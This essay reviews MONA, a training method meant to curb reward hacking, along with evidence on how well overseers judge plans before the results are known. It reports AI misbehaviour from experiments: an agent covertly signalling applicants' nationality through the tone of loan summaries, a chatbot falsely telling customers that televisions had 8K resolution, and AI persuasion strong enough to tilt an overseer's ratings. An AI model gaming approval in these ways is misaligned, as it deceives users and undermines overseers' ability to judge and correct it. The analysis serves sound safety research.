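Ngo's worry applies most clearly to an overseer who foresees a high reward but not the bad way the AI would get it, a case Filan described to Lindner. Filan thought such an overseer could do more harm than one who foresees less. He compared this to an internet joke in which the least and most intelligent people reach the same sensible conclusion and only those in the middle get it wrong.

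One of Filan's examples was an AI that hands its task to something else that pursues goals, such as a computer program, a company or another person. The overseer can check that the AI has set the right target and correctly predict that the helper will reach it, possibly without knowing how. A rule against creating such helpers would be hard to apply, since even asking a friend to do something is a little like creating one. Lindner replied that the overseer is then basing her approval on the expected result, because she has decided in advance that anything which reaches the target is good. He called this the main thing to avoid when designing approval and said his team had no general solution.

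In another example, which Filan admitted was unrealistic, an AI makes chemicals and happens to make one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it and then giving it a thumbs up, so she gives the AI a thumbs up now for being on the right track. Lindner accepted that MONA would fail if the overseer reasoned like this. But he thought an overseer who watched a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who gave her rating after taking it.

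An evaluator who judges a plan in advance has an advantage, because the plan has not yet affected her judgement. She loses this advantage if she forecasts only her later rating, or the later profit, without asking how it would come about.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval score, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do it.
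2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer passes either of these predictions to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and bases approval on the reward this earns.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on what happens there.
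6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer works out approval from the reward it earned, exactly as ordinary RL would.

Approval is based on forecasts in the first three and on actual results in the last three. Farquhar and colleagues expect that relying more on results will raise measured rewards and reduce safety.

Hiring a better forecaster lets the agent learn strategies that the overseer wouldn't have understood, but it creates a new principal-agent problem. In the loan task, for example, if market traders noticed that a summary secretly conveyed nationality, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the hack without knowing it existed. Markets also normally pay traders according to what happens, so results that MONA keeps out of the agent's reward can still affect its training through the forecaster's pay. A research team on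 a fixed fee wouldn't have this incentive, but it might have less reason to forecast carefully.

When the overseer finishes the task, the agent gains nothing from starting a hack that the overseer would almost certainly not complete. It can still gain from starting one that the overseer might unknowingly complete, and from nudging them to complete it. When the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator is slightly safer, because the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. The last method on the list is ordinary RL and has no safety benefit.

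### Approval based on played-out results

Farquhar and colleagues tested one results-based method on the loan task, in which an agent summarises an application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. They kept the training myopic but gave the summary to a frozen copy of a model (one that no longer learns), which made the loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary, replacing a language model's rating.

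The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later self in this setup, but it quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to that tone. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed, so the hack had returned despite the myopic training.

Two summaries that the team published from the loan task show how tone can convey this information. The applications were identical except that one described a Welsh woman, whose loan the data marked for acceptance, and the other an English woman, whose loan it marked for rejection. Both women earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. Neither summary mentioned nationality. The Welsh applicant's summary described her finances as healthy, although she had only $355 a year to spare. The English applicant's summary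 described the same margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration.

The experiment is good evidence that short-sighted training isn't enough if results determine the approval. The agent needs only a later process that it can influence and that affects its score, which could involve a frozen model, a customer or a manager. But the team tested only one task, and its reward was faulty by design because the data rewarded discrimination by nationality. Any method that passed this reward back to the summary would have encouraged discrimination, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the measure of results is sound.

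### Showing evaluators what happened next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *RLHS*, from an experiment in which the measure of results was sound. They argue that people who rate a chatbot's answer on the spot have to guess how useful it will be, and that the chatbot can influence the guess. Training then rewards it for raising false hopes. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is to simulate what the user does next and what comes of it, and show this to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

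Most of their tests took place in an invented online shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses from three products. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask. If the customer buys nothing, the true value of the conversation is 0. If the purchase lacks the required feature, the value is −1. Otherwise, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is 0.8 if the customer pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800.

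Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer, simulate the outcomes and choose the better of two conversations. They collected 10,000 such choices to train smaller models for each type of task. When ratings were given on the spot, customer satisfaction rose during training while the true value fell below zero. One model trained this way falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution. When ratings were given after the simulated outcomes were shown, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the model answered correctly that none of the televisions qualified. The researchers found a similar contrast in restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

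They then recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

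People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The effect on sycophancy in general was much smaller. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the hindsight model scored 0.667.

These results are strong evidence against rating a chatbot by how satisfied its users feel at the end of a conversation. They are weaker evidence against MONA, because the customer could judge only from what the chatbot said. An overseer with access to the table of features would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without seeing any result. A fairer test would compare hindsight with a well-informed evaluator's forecast of whether the purchase would suit the customer.

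Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang's team is working on a single-step problem, and they would leave that problem to methods such as scalable oversight. They cite the loan task as an example of the harm hindsight can do.

The disagreement comes partly from the difference between the two tasks. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the rating doesn't rely on what the chatbot says about the products. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, as in the fourth method on DeepMind's list, but it gets a bad rating if it persuades someone to buy a television without 8K resolution. In the loan task, influencing the decision got a good score because the score itself was wrong. Results therefore seem useful when the agent can't affect how they are measured and the measure captures what people want. This is compatible with DeepMind's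 advice that MONA is most valuable when the available measures of outcomes are imperfect.

The dispute is harder to settle for long tasks. A chatbot advising on a television purchase can't change the television's specifications, but an agent that works for weeks may change the records, software or people that later measurements depend on. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages. DeepMind is mainly concerned with such processes, although its own evidence on results-based approval comes from a task with only two steps.

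### Approval learned from past cases

An overseer can also learn from the outcomes of earlier cases without seeing the result of the action under review, as experienced managers routinely do. Heath tried a simple version of this in his 2026 experiments on the Camera Dropbox grid.

Heath built five kinds of approval. One was DeepMind's exact calculation, and two others added random noise or deliberate mistakes to it. The remaining two used a pair of small statistical models trained on examples from recorded runs. Given the time, the state of the grid and the proposed move, one model estimated the probability that the run would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the more refined of these two versions, Heath adjusted the models so that their probabilities better matched how often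 each outcome occurred.

He varied the number of examples, the length of training and whether the agent looked one step ahead or four. Heavy reward hacking didn't return in any of the runs with learned approval, but the agents mostly failed at the task. The best run used 512 examples and 1,536 training steps, and it had a success rate of 11.9% and an average score of −0.363. That is only a little better than the −0.50 that an agent would get under DeepMind's scoring if it used up all 50 moves without pushing in a box.

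Longer training might produce useful behaviour or bring the hacking back, and Heath's runs were too short to show which. His experiments also left out the results-based methods on DeepMind's list, which he suggests testing next, so they don't show whether safety declines steadily as approval depends more on results. Heath's models could learn to penalise hacking because a program can easily tell which runs on a four-by-four grid ended in a hack. Even with much better results on the grid, the method could be hard to apply in the situations MONA is meant for, because people may be unable to label the past cases correctly.

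## Can evaluators tell which plans will work?

MONA's overseer has to recognise a good step before anyone knows what it leads to. The case for the method depends on this being easier than thinking of the step. Lindner is confident that it is easier, because he recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have written himself. Several researchers have measured how well people judge ideas in advance, and the first studies didn't involve AI.

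### Circus managers and performers

In the circus industry, performers create new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked which group was better at predicting what audiences would like. He recruited 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs. Each watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and predicted what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. A group of 150 laypeople made the same predictions. Berg then showed one video each to 13,248 members of the public and recorded how much they enjoyed it, whether they shared it, and how much of a small cash bonus they gave to the performers.

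Creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, but they overrated their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, managers were no better than laypeople, and people who did both jobs were more accurate than managers but less accurate than creators. Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains that managers tended to undervalue unusual acts, although some of the most successful videos were very unusual. The managers made these errors even though most of them had once been creators themselves.

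Berg thinks creators judge better because they spend time looking for new combinations of ideas, while managers go straight to comparing an idea with what has worked before. He tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning people either to invent new products or to describe criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. The inventors were significantly more likely to put the best idea first. But the best idea was also highly novel, so the test favoured anyone open to novelty. It doesn't show that inventors are better at rejecting novel ideas that would fail.

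These results count against a simple version of the claim that judging is easier than making. The better judges were people who still made acts, which fits Mowshowitz's remark that evaluating a chess position and finding a good move are nearly the same skill. The results are also a reason not to rely on an agent's evaluation of its own plan. If the results carry over to MONA, overseers might judge better after working out a next step of their own. In the safest method on DeepMind's list, overseers already do something similar when they predict how they would finish the task themselves.

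Creators lost some of their advantage if their own poor ideas had succeeded in the past. A lucky success may have taught them the wrong lesson, which is a risk for anyone who learns from results. But Berg's judges had an easier job than most managers. They watched a finished act and predicted only how the public would react, while someone who approves a plan must also judge whether people can carry it out.

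### Unfamiliar research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied proposals that nobody had yet carried out, by running an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

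The evaluators disagreed a great deal. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators for another 19%. Researchers who had published on the diseases gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't. The team also compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's papers. Scores were about one point higher for the most distant match than for the closest. Because the team assigned proposals at random, it could conclude that this distance caused the difference. If only the closest experts had ranked the proposals, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places.

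Novelty mattered even more. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the estimated score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all scores (2.6). This estimate is based on 689 scores of proposals from inside the university. Scores dropped mainly for the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised them.

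The team attributes this to experts noticing more flaws in work close to their own and misunderstanding ideas that don't fit what they know. But nobody observed which proposals would have succeeded, so the experiment can't show how accurate the scores were. The team also couldn't assign novelty at random, and it accepts that very novel projects may really have worse prospects on average.

A penalty for novelty would have mixed effects under MONA. Lindner expects overseers to give the groundwork for a hack a lower score because it will look odd to them. These evaluators did mark down unfamiliar proposals, which gives his expectation some support, but the same habit would also discourage an agent's best unconventional ideas. The effect of distance is more worrying, because if people see fewer flaws in work further from their expertise, they may score an agent more generously as it moves into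 subjects they know less well. Averaging the scores of many overseers would reduce noise but would not remove a shared bias.

### Where judges did better

People have sometimes made good forecasts. In 2016 economists asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment with 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task, some of which used money. The experts' average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank and field made no difference to accuracy.

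This is encouraging for an overseer who can consult a panel. The MONA paper allows for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, and this experiment suggests that even a plain average of forecasts can be much more accurate than a typical expert's forecast. But the experts were predicting how people would respond to incentives, which researchers had studied for decades. Training also favors proposals that impress the overseer, whereas nobody chose the 15 treatments to impress the experts.

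To build its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to rate them. At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the confident ones, agreement rose to 68%. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

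If one proposal in each pair is better, and researchers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means that each researcher picks the better one only about 62% of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). If they make the same mistakes, the figure could be lower than 62%. Lindner may well recognise great proposals, but his colleagues might not choose the same ones. TASTE doesn't show who would be right, because it compares researchers' judgements with each other, not with the results of the research.

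The rise to 68% also has two possible causes. Discussion may have improved the ratings, or the confident ratings may have come from easier comparisons. During training, an overseer can't always skip the hard comparisons, although a designer could give less weight to scores the overseer is unsure about.

### Forecasts written to win approval

Public works have a much longer record of plans and results. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compares the cost decision-makers expected when they decided to build with the actual cost at completion, after adjusting for inflation.

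| Type of project | Average cost above the estimate |
|---|---|
| Rail | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Roads | 20% |
| All projects | 28% |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and estimates did not become more accurate over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters gained experience. They doubted that a whole profession could stay too optimistic for so long without learning from it. Promoters had strong reasons to make projects look cheap and faced little punishment for being wrong, so the team concluded that lying best explained the pattern.

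They didn't claim to have proved this, since they had no direct evidence of what the forecasters intended. The best evidence of intent came from Martin Wachs's earlier interviews with American officials, consultants and planners. Many told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its expected passenger numbers to please an elected official. But Wachs had studied only a few projects and described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

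The one-sided errors could also arise without anyone lying. Suppose a ministry chooses between ten projects that would each really cost 100, and honest forecasters are equally likely to estimate 80 or 120 for each. The ministry builds the one with the lowest estimate. At least one estimate will be 80 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so almost every project it builds will cost 25% more than expected. The estimates are right on average, but choosing the lowest one favors projects whose costs were underestimated. Still, a ministry could learn to allow for this, so the lack of improvement over 70 years would still be puzzling.

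MONA training selects in much the same way. An agent tries many actions, and training strengthens those that score highest, including some that the overseer overrated. The agent can therefore learn to exploit honest errors in approval without intending to mislead anyone.

### Error, lie or neither

The argument over the cost figures became unusually bitter in 2018. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that didn't fit how large projects work. They denied there was any evidence that delusion and deception were the main causes of cost rises, according to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. They also objected that the sample wasn't representative, and that the team should have started from the budget set when contracts are signed, which comes later and is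 usually closer to the final cost.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. The budget at signing is suitable for judging contractors. But they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information, which a budget drawn up after the decision can't show. They had already said in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative, and expected the real overruns to be worse because managers of bad projects are less willing to release their figures. Later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects supported the original results. They also pointed out that Love's own earlier research had found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from contract signing.

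There is strong evidence that large projects usually cost more than the approved estimate, but the cause is less certain. Flyvbjerg's own position seems to have softened. The 2002 article rejected optimism as a primary cause, while the 2018 reply attributes overruns to "behavioral bias", a term that covers both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) also treats both as root causes, and gives misrepresentation more weight where political and organisational pressure is high. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate what their own plans will take, depends on flawed research methods.

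These figures describe the forecasts approvers received, not what they believed. Some may have expected a higher cost and approved the project anyway, and others, like the official in Wachs's interview, wanted the low number. So the record doesn't prove that a careful approver would have been fooled. It does show that a proposal can understate costs when its author gains from approval and loses little if the forecast is wrong. MONA's agent is in that position, because later outcomes don't change the score for its step.

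Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommended penalties for forecasters who are repeatedly or foreseeably wrong. MONA's designers can't penalize the agent this way without letting results affect its reward, which MONA rules out. They can use another of the team's remedies, reference class forecasting, in which an evaluator starts from the results of similar past projects. An overseer who received an estimate of $1 billion for a railway could add the average overrun of 45% and plan for $1.45 billion. MONA permits this correction because it uses results from past projects, not the outcome of the plan under review. But an agent rewarded for plans that look low-cost could learn to lower its estimates further to offset the correction, and the overseer would need another way to check them.

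### Move 37

Go is a cleaner test of human judgement, because a program can check afterwards whether a move was good. Modern Go programs rate AlphaGo's move 37 as correct, but not all of its strange moves. The MONA paper says no human overseer could have predicted how good move 37 was, but Filan told Lindner he doubted this.

Filan thought that a strong amateur would have scored the move low but that a top professional in March 2016 might have scored it high. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate such a move before scoring it. Filan agreed that people took the move seriously but said they didn't clearly see it as the best one.

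That difference matters under MONA because training favours whichever action scores highest. Suppose experts give move 37 a 50% chance of winning the game and an ordinary move a 52% chance (these numbers are invented). The agent learns the ordinary move, even if move 37 actually wins 60% of the time. For the agent to learn a brilliant move, the experts must rank it above every alternative the agent might play, though they don't have to find it themselves.

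Filan's proposed experiment, in which a program as good as a strong (5-dan) amateur supplies the approval, would measure how much playing strength the agent loses this way. If the evaluator doesn't change, the agent can improve only up to a limit. Once it always plays the move the evaluator rates highest, it has nothing more to learn, whereas ordinary RL can keep improving by learning from who wins. The experiment would show how far that limit is above the amateur's own level.

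Filan also suggested letting the evaluator look some moves ahead. A typical game has some 200 moves, but looking about ten ahead would be enough for many of the new openings that puzzle people, so the evaluator might catch much of what it would miss at a single glance. When they spoke in 2025, both men thought someone like a graduate student could run the experiment with an open-source version of AlphaGo, although it would need a lot of computing power.

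Even a very good result would be stronger evidence about MONA's performance than about its safety. In Go, the designers want to win, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in other settings, an incomprehensible strategy with a high reward may be brilliant, or it may have reached a situation where the reward no longer measures what people want. They don't think people can generally tell which.

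### An agent with better judgement than its overseer

AI agents may already make better research choices in AI than the people who would oversee them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, using eight open-ended tasks such as choosing training data for a language model. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor.

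The 24 human experts had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, a model would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert all 40. It cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. An automated check for cheating flagged none of its final submissions.

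The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Designers have less need for approval in such tasks because they can measure the result directly. The advantage might be smaller in research whose value takes years to establish.

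TasteVal also tests more than foresight, because the model sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next. An agent trained with MONA could do this too, since MONA limits what the agent is rewarded for, not what it observes. But its overseer would have to score each experiment before it is run. If she prefers the experiments she would have run herself, training will remove some of the agent's advantage.

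She might still recognise a better experiment once she sees it, as Lindner expects. TasteVal doesn't test this, because its experts designed their own experiments and never rated a model's. A useful follow-up would show experts pairs of proposed experiments, ask which would lead to more progress, and then run both. That would measure the skill an overseer needs under MONA when the agent is already stronger in the field. Another AI could do the scoring, but designers would then have to know that its judgement was good and honest.

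### When the agent argues for its own plan

An overseer who can't see the merit of a proposal will want to hear the agent's reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how strongly an AI can influence people in a written conversation. AI systems competed against human persuaders, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a human or an AI.

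The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to a charity.

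Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human reply length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. But their experiments don't show that an overseer would approve bad plans. The participants were members of the public discussing political questions, which often have no correct answer, and they had no duty to check what they read. Someone who changes their mind after receiving accurate information may also be judging better than before. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), so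 knowledge gave only limited protection.

For an overseer, how much an agent's arguments raise scores matters less than whether they raise some plans' scores more than others. If an agent could raise every plan's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same and training would still favour the best plan. The ranking can change when some bad plans are easier to argue for than good ones. Suppose an overseer would give a sound plan 60 and a flawed one 55 without any argument. If the agent's case adds 5 points to the sound plan and 14 to the flawed one, the flawed plan wins by 69 to 65. Training then rewards both the flawed plan and the way of arguing that made it win.

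Designers can make this harder. Limiting the length of the agent's case would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, although the AI would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater. A strict limit could also keep out evidence that the overseer needs. Limiting only the argument, while allowing as many test results and calculations as the overseer can check, may work better. The overseer could also score each plan before and after reading the agent's case, then re-examine any plan whose score changes a lot.

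### Whether AI can help the overseer

An AI assistant might make the overseer a better judge. Hackenburg and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable facts per conversation, but they moved opinion by only 1.0 point more than before, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

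The result may not carry over to overseers, because the debaters were learning to make a case and an overseer has to assess one. The debaters also had to argue without the tool after the coaching ended, whereas an overseer could use an AI assistant while she scores plans. It could look up the aerospace engineering behind a question about bolts, or list past projects that went over budget. But its explanations could sway her, just as the agent's own case could. To find out whether the assistant helps, designers would need to compare her scores with and without it against how the plans turned out. They could do this on test plans and keep the outcomes out of the agent's reward.

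## What happened in firms that paid for forecasts and firms that paid for results

MONA is meant to make an agent cheat in milder ways by training it on how good its plans look in advance rather than on their results. Firms have used both kinds of reward on people. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid the executives who developed its overseas projects partly on forecasts of what the projects would be worth. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, paid its branch staff partly for the number of products they sold. Both cases are well known because they ended in scandal, and bonus schemes that work are rarely investigated, so the two cases can't show which kind of reward fails more often. But they show how people cheated under each scheme and what made the cheating harmful.

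### Enron's project bonuses

Enron invested more than $7 billion abroad in power plants, pipelines and waterworks. *Enron Spanned the Globe with High-Risk Projects* (Grimaldi, 2002), a Washington Post article, reported that executives received multimillion-dollar bonuses for signing these deals. The bonuses depended on a project's estimated long-term value, not its actual earnings. Louis Wells, a Harvard Business School professor who had studied the investments, said the system encouraged executives to gamble without regard to risk.

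Rebecca Mark, who headed Enron's international division during its most aggressive period, had a contract that complicates this picture a little. FindLaw's *Executive Employment Agreement* (2015) reproduces the terms she agreed with Enron in 1998, which gave her bonuses of $1,027,112 for a project called SARAS and $2,316,909 for one in Puerto Rico. She gained the right to both sums immediately. Half the money was due when she signed the contract and half when commercial operations began, subject to adjustment under a separate bonus plan, which also contained the formula. Part of the bonus therefore depended on a result, but an early one, since a plant can start running and then lose money for 20 years.

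Pay of this kind can greatly reward optimism. Suppose a plant costs $250 million and will earn $30 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $255 million today, so the project is worth about $5 million after costs. A developer who forecasts $33 million a year raises the estimated value to about $31 million. If the bonus is a fixed share of that value, it grows almost sixfold. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to notice a 10% error in a 20-year forecast.

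It is less clear who checked Enron's forecasts. Enron's agenda for an August 2000 board meeting lists several South American projects for approval. On some other deals, the board only received information, because a group of top executives called the Office of the Chairman had already approved them. Mark's 1998 contract made her a member of that office. This put a developer in the group that approved deals, though it doesn't show that she approved her own projects. The agenda also doesn't show who settled the projected values behind the bonuses, and directors can approve a deal without testing the forecast behind it.

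The projects seem to have done badly. Grimaldi found no sign that Enron had earned anything from them. Jeffrey Skilling, a senior executive, told academic researchers in 2001 that the overseas investments "had not earned compensatory rates of return". Skilling had a reason to be harsh, because he was Mark's chief rival for the top job. An Enron spokesman said many of the projects were still good. In an internal review of its wider investment portfolio, Enron found that 43% of the capital it had invested in debt was not performing or had problems.

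One of the most troubled projects was a $3 billion power plant at Dabhol in India. The World Bank had rejected it as not financially feasible, but this made little difference because Enron could seek approval elsewhere. It found other backers, including an American government agency that insures foreign investments. By early 2002 the plant was up for sale, and Enron was unlikely to recover its full investment. Indian state companies and banks took it over in 2005 and had it running again in July 2007, according to IJGlobal's *Dabhol trouble*.

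Enron also used forecasts in a more elaborate scheme involving a gas pipeline from Bolivia to Brazil. It wanted to count the pipeline's projected revenue immediately, but accounting rules didn't allow this while the pipeline fed a power plant that Enron itself ran. In 1999 it sold 13% of the plant for $11.3 million to a partnership that its finance chief controlled, then booked $65 million in revenue before the pipeline had delivered any gas. Two years later it bought the stake back for $14.4 million. The purpose was to impress investors rather than to increase a developer's bonus, but here too people gained from a forecast as if it were a result.

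### Lying about a target

Enron's developers gained from forecasts that were too high, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on reaching a target gains from a forecast that is too low. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that tying pay to budget targets rewards people for lying.

Suppose a sales manager thinks that next year's sales are equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110. The firm asks for a forecast, adopts it as the target, and pays the manager $9,000 if sales reach it. If the manager honestly forecasts 100, she earns the bonus two times in three, or $6,000 on average. If she forecasts 90, she earns $9,000 every time. She gains $3,000 on average by understating expected sales, and the firm orders too little stock.

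Thresholds also reward people for moving sales from one period to another. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published, describes the bonuses for branch bankers in early 2012. About nine qualifying sales a day could earn a banker $250 for the quarter, about 11 could earn $500, and 13 could earn $800. If the same levels applied in two successive quarters, a banker who averaged 11 sales a day over the half-year could earn three different amounts:

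| Daily sales, first quarter | Daily sales, second quarter | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | $750 |
| 11 | 11 | $1,000 |
| 13 | 9 | $1,050 |

Bankers at Wells Fargo moved sales in this way. Each January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets and extra rewards, and bankers often held back accounts in December to open them in January. A flat payment for every sale would remove the reason to delay sales or understate forecasts, but bankers would still have a reason to invent sales.

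### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's branch division set goals for how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, its staff should sell. Daily scorecards showed employees and managers their progress against the plan. In September 2016 the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. The penalty was $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017). One of the regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that "may not have been authorized", though these were not proven to be fake. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules.

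Managers had seen the problem early. Internal investigators counted 63 cases of employees manipulating sales in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. That year Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the branch division, wrote in an email that a bank paying its staff only for daily sales was "asking for trouble", and she recommended balancing sales against measures of quality.

The bank did measure quality, by tracking the proportion of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. In 2010 the bank began to threaten district managers with lower bonuses if their figure was under 85%. But employees could fake this measure too. Some moved money from a customer's existing account into a new one, or paid in their own money and took it out again. Suspected cases were most common in early 2012. The data start only in May 2011, so they can't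 show whether the 2010 rule caused the increase.

Farquhar and colleagues use "patching" for this kind of response, in which a designer notices bad behaviour and changes the reward to stop encouraging it. Patching works only if someone can detect the behaviour, and the bank's patch gave its staff a second number to falsify. Investigators could still see from the measure that sales quality was falling as the goals became harder to meet.

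Requiring managers' approval would not obviously have helped, because many managers approved of what was happening. The head of the Arizona branches told a district manager to keep the proportion of funded accounts above the bank's 87.5% guideline, but warned that aiming for 100% would mean lost opportunities. One of her managers complained that branches were learning to open several accounts on the same day for customers with "false customer needs". Tolstedt held Arizona up as a model. Sales also made up a third of the requirements for district managers' own bonuses. MONA assumes an overseer who wants what the designers want, whereas these managers shared their employees' incentives.

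The bonuses were also only part of what drove the misconduct at Wells Fargo. Pressure from managers was the reason employees most often gave for breaking the rules. Some supervisors called several times a day to ask about sales, and many employees thought they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. A $500 bonus every three months is a weak motive for fraud compared with the threat of dismissal. Both the bonus and the threat depended on sales results, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed.

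The report's weakness is that the directors were investigating a bank they oversaw. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) described it as an in-house analysis that was only nominally independent, and noted that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors in charge. This conflict of interest is a good reason to be cautious about the report's claim that managers kept the board uninformed. It casts less doubt on the account of how bankers met their targets, which drew on 100 interviews and the bank's own data.

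### An experiment with loan officers

An experiment can separate these influences better than a scandal can. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) paid loan officers from Indian banks to judge real applications for small business loans. A lender had processed the applications earlier, so the team already knew which borrowers had repaid. More than 200 officers made over 14,000 decisions under pay schemes that the team assigned at random. The three main schemes paid these amounts, in rupees, for each application:

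| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

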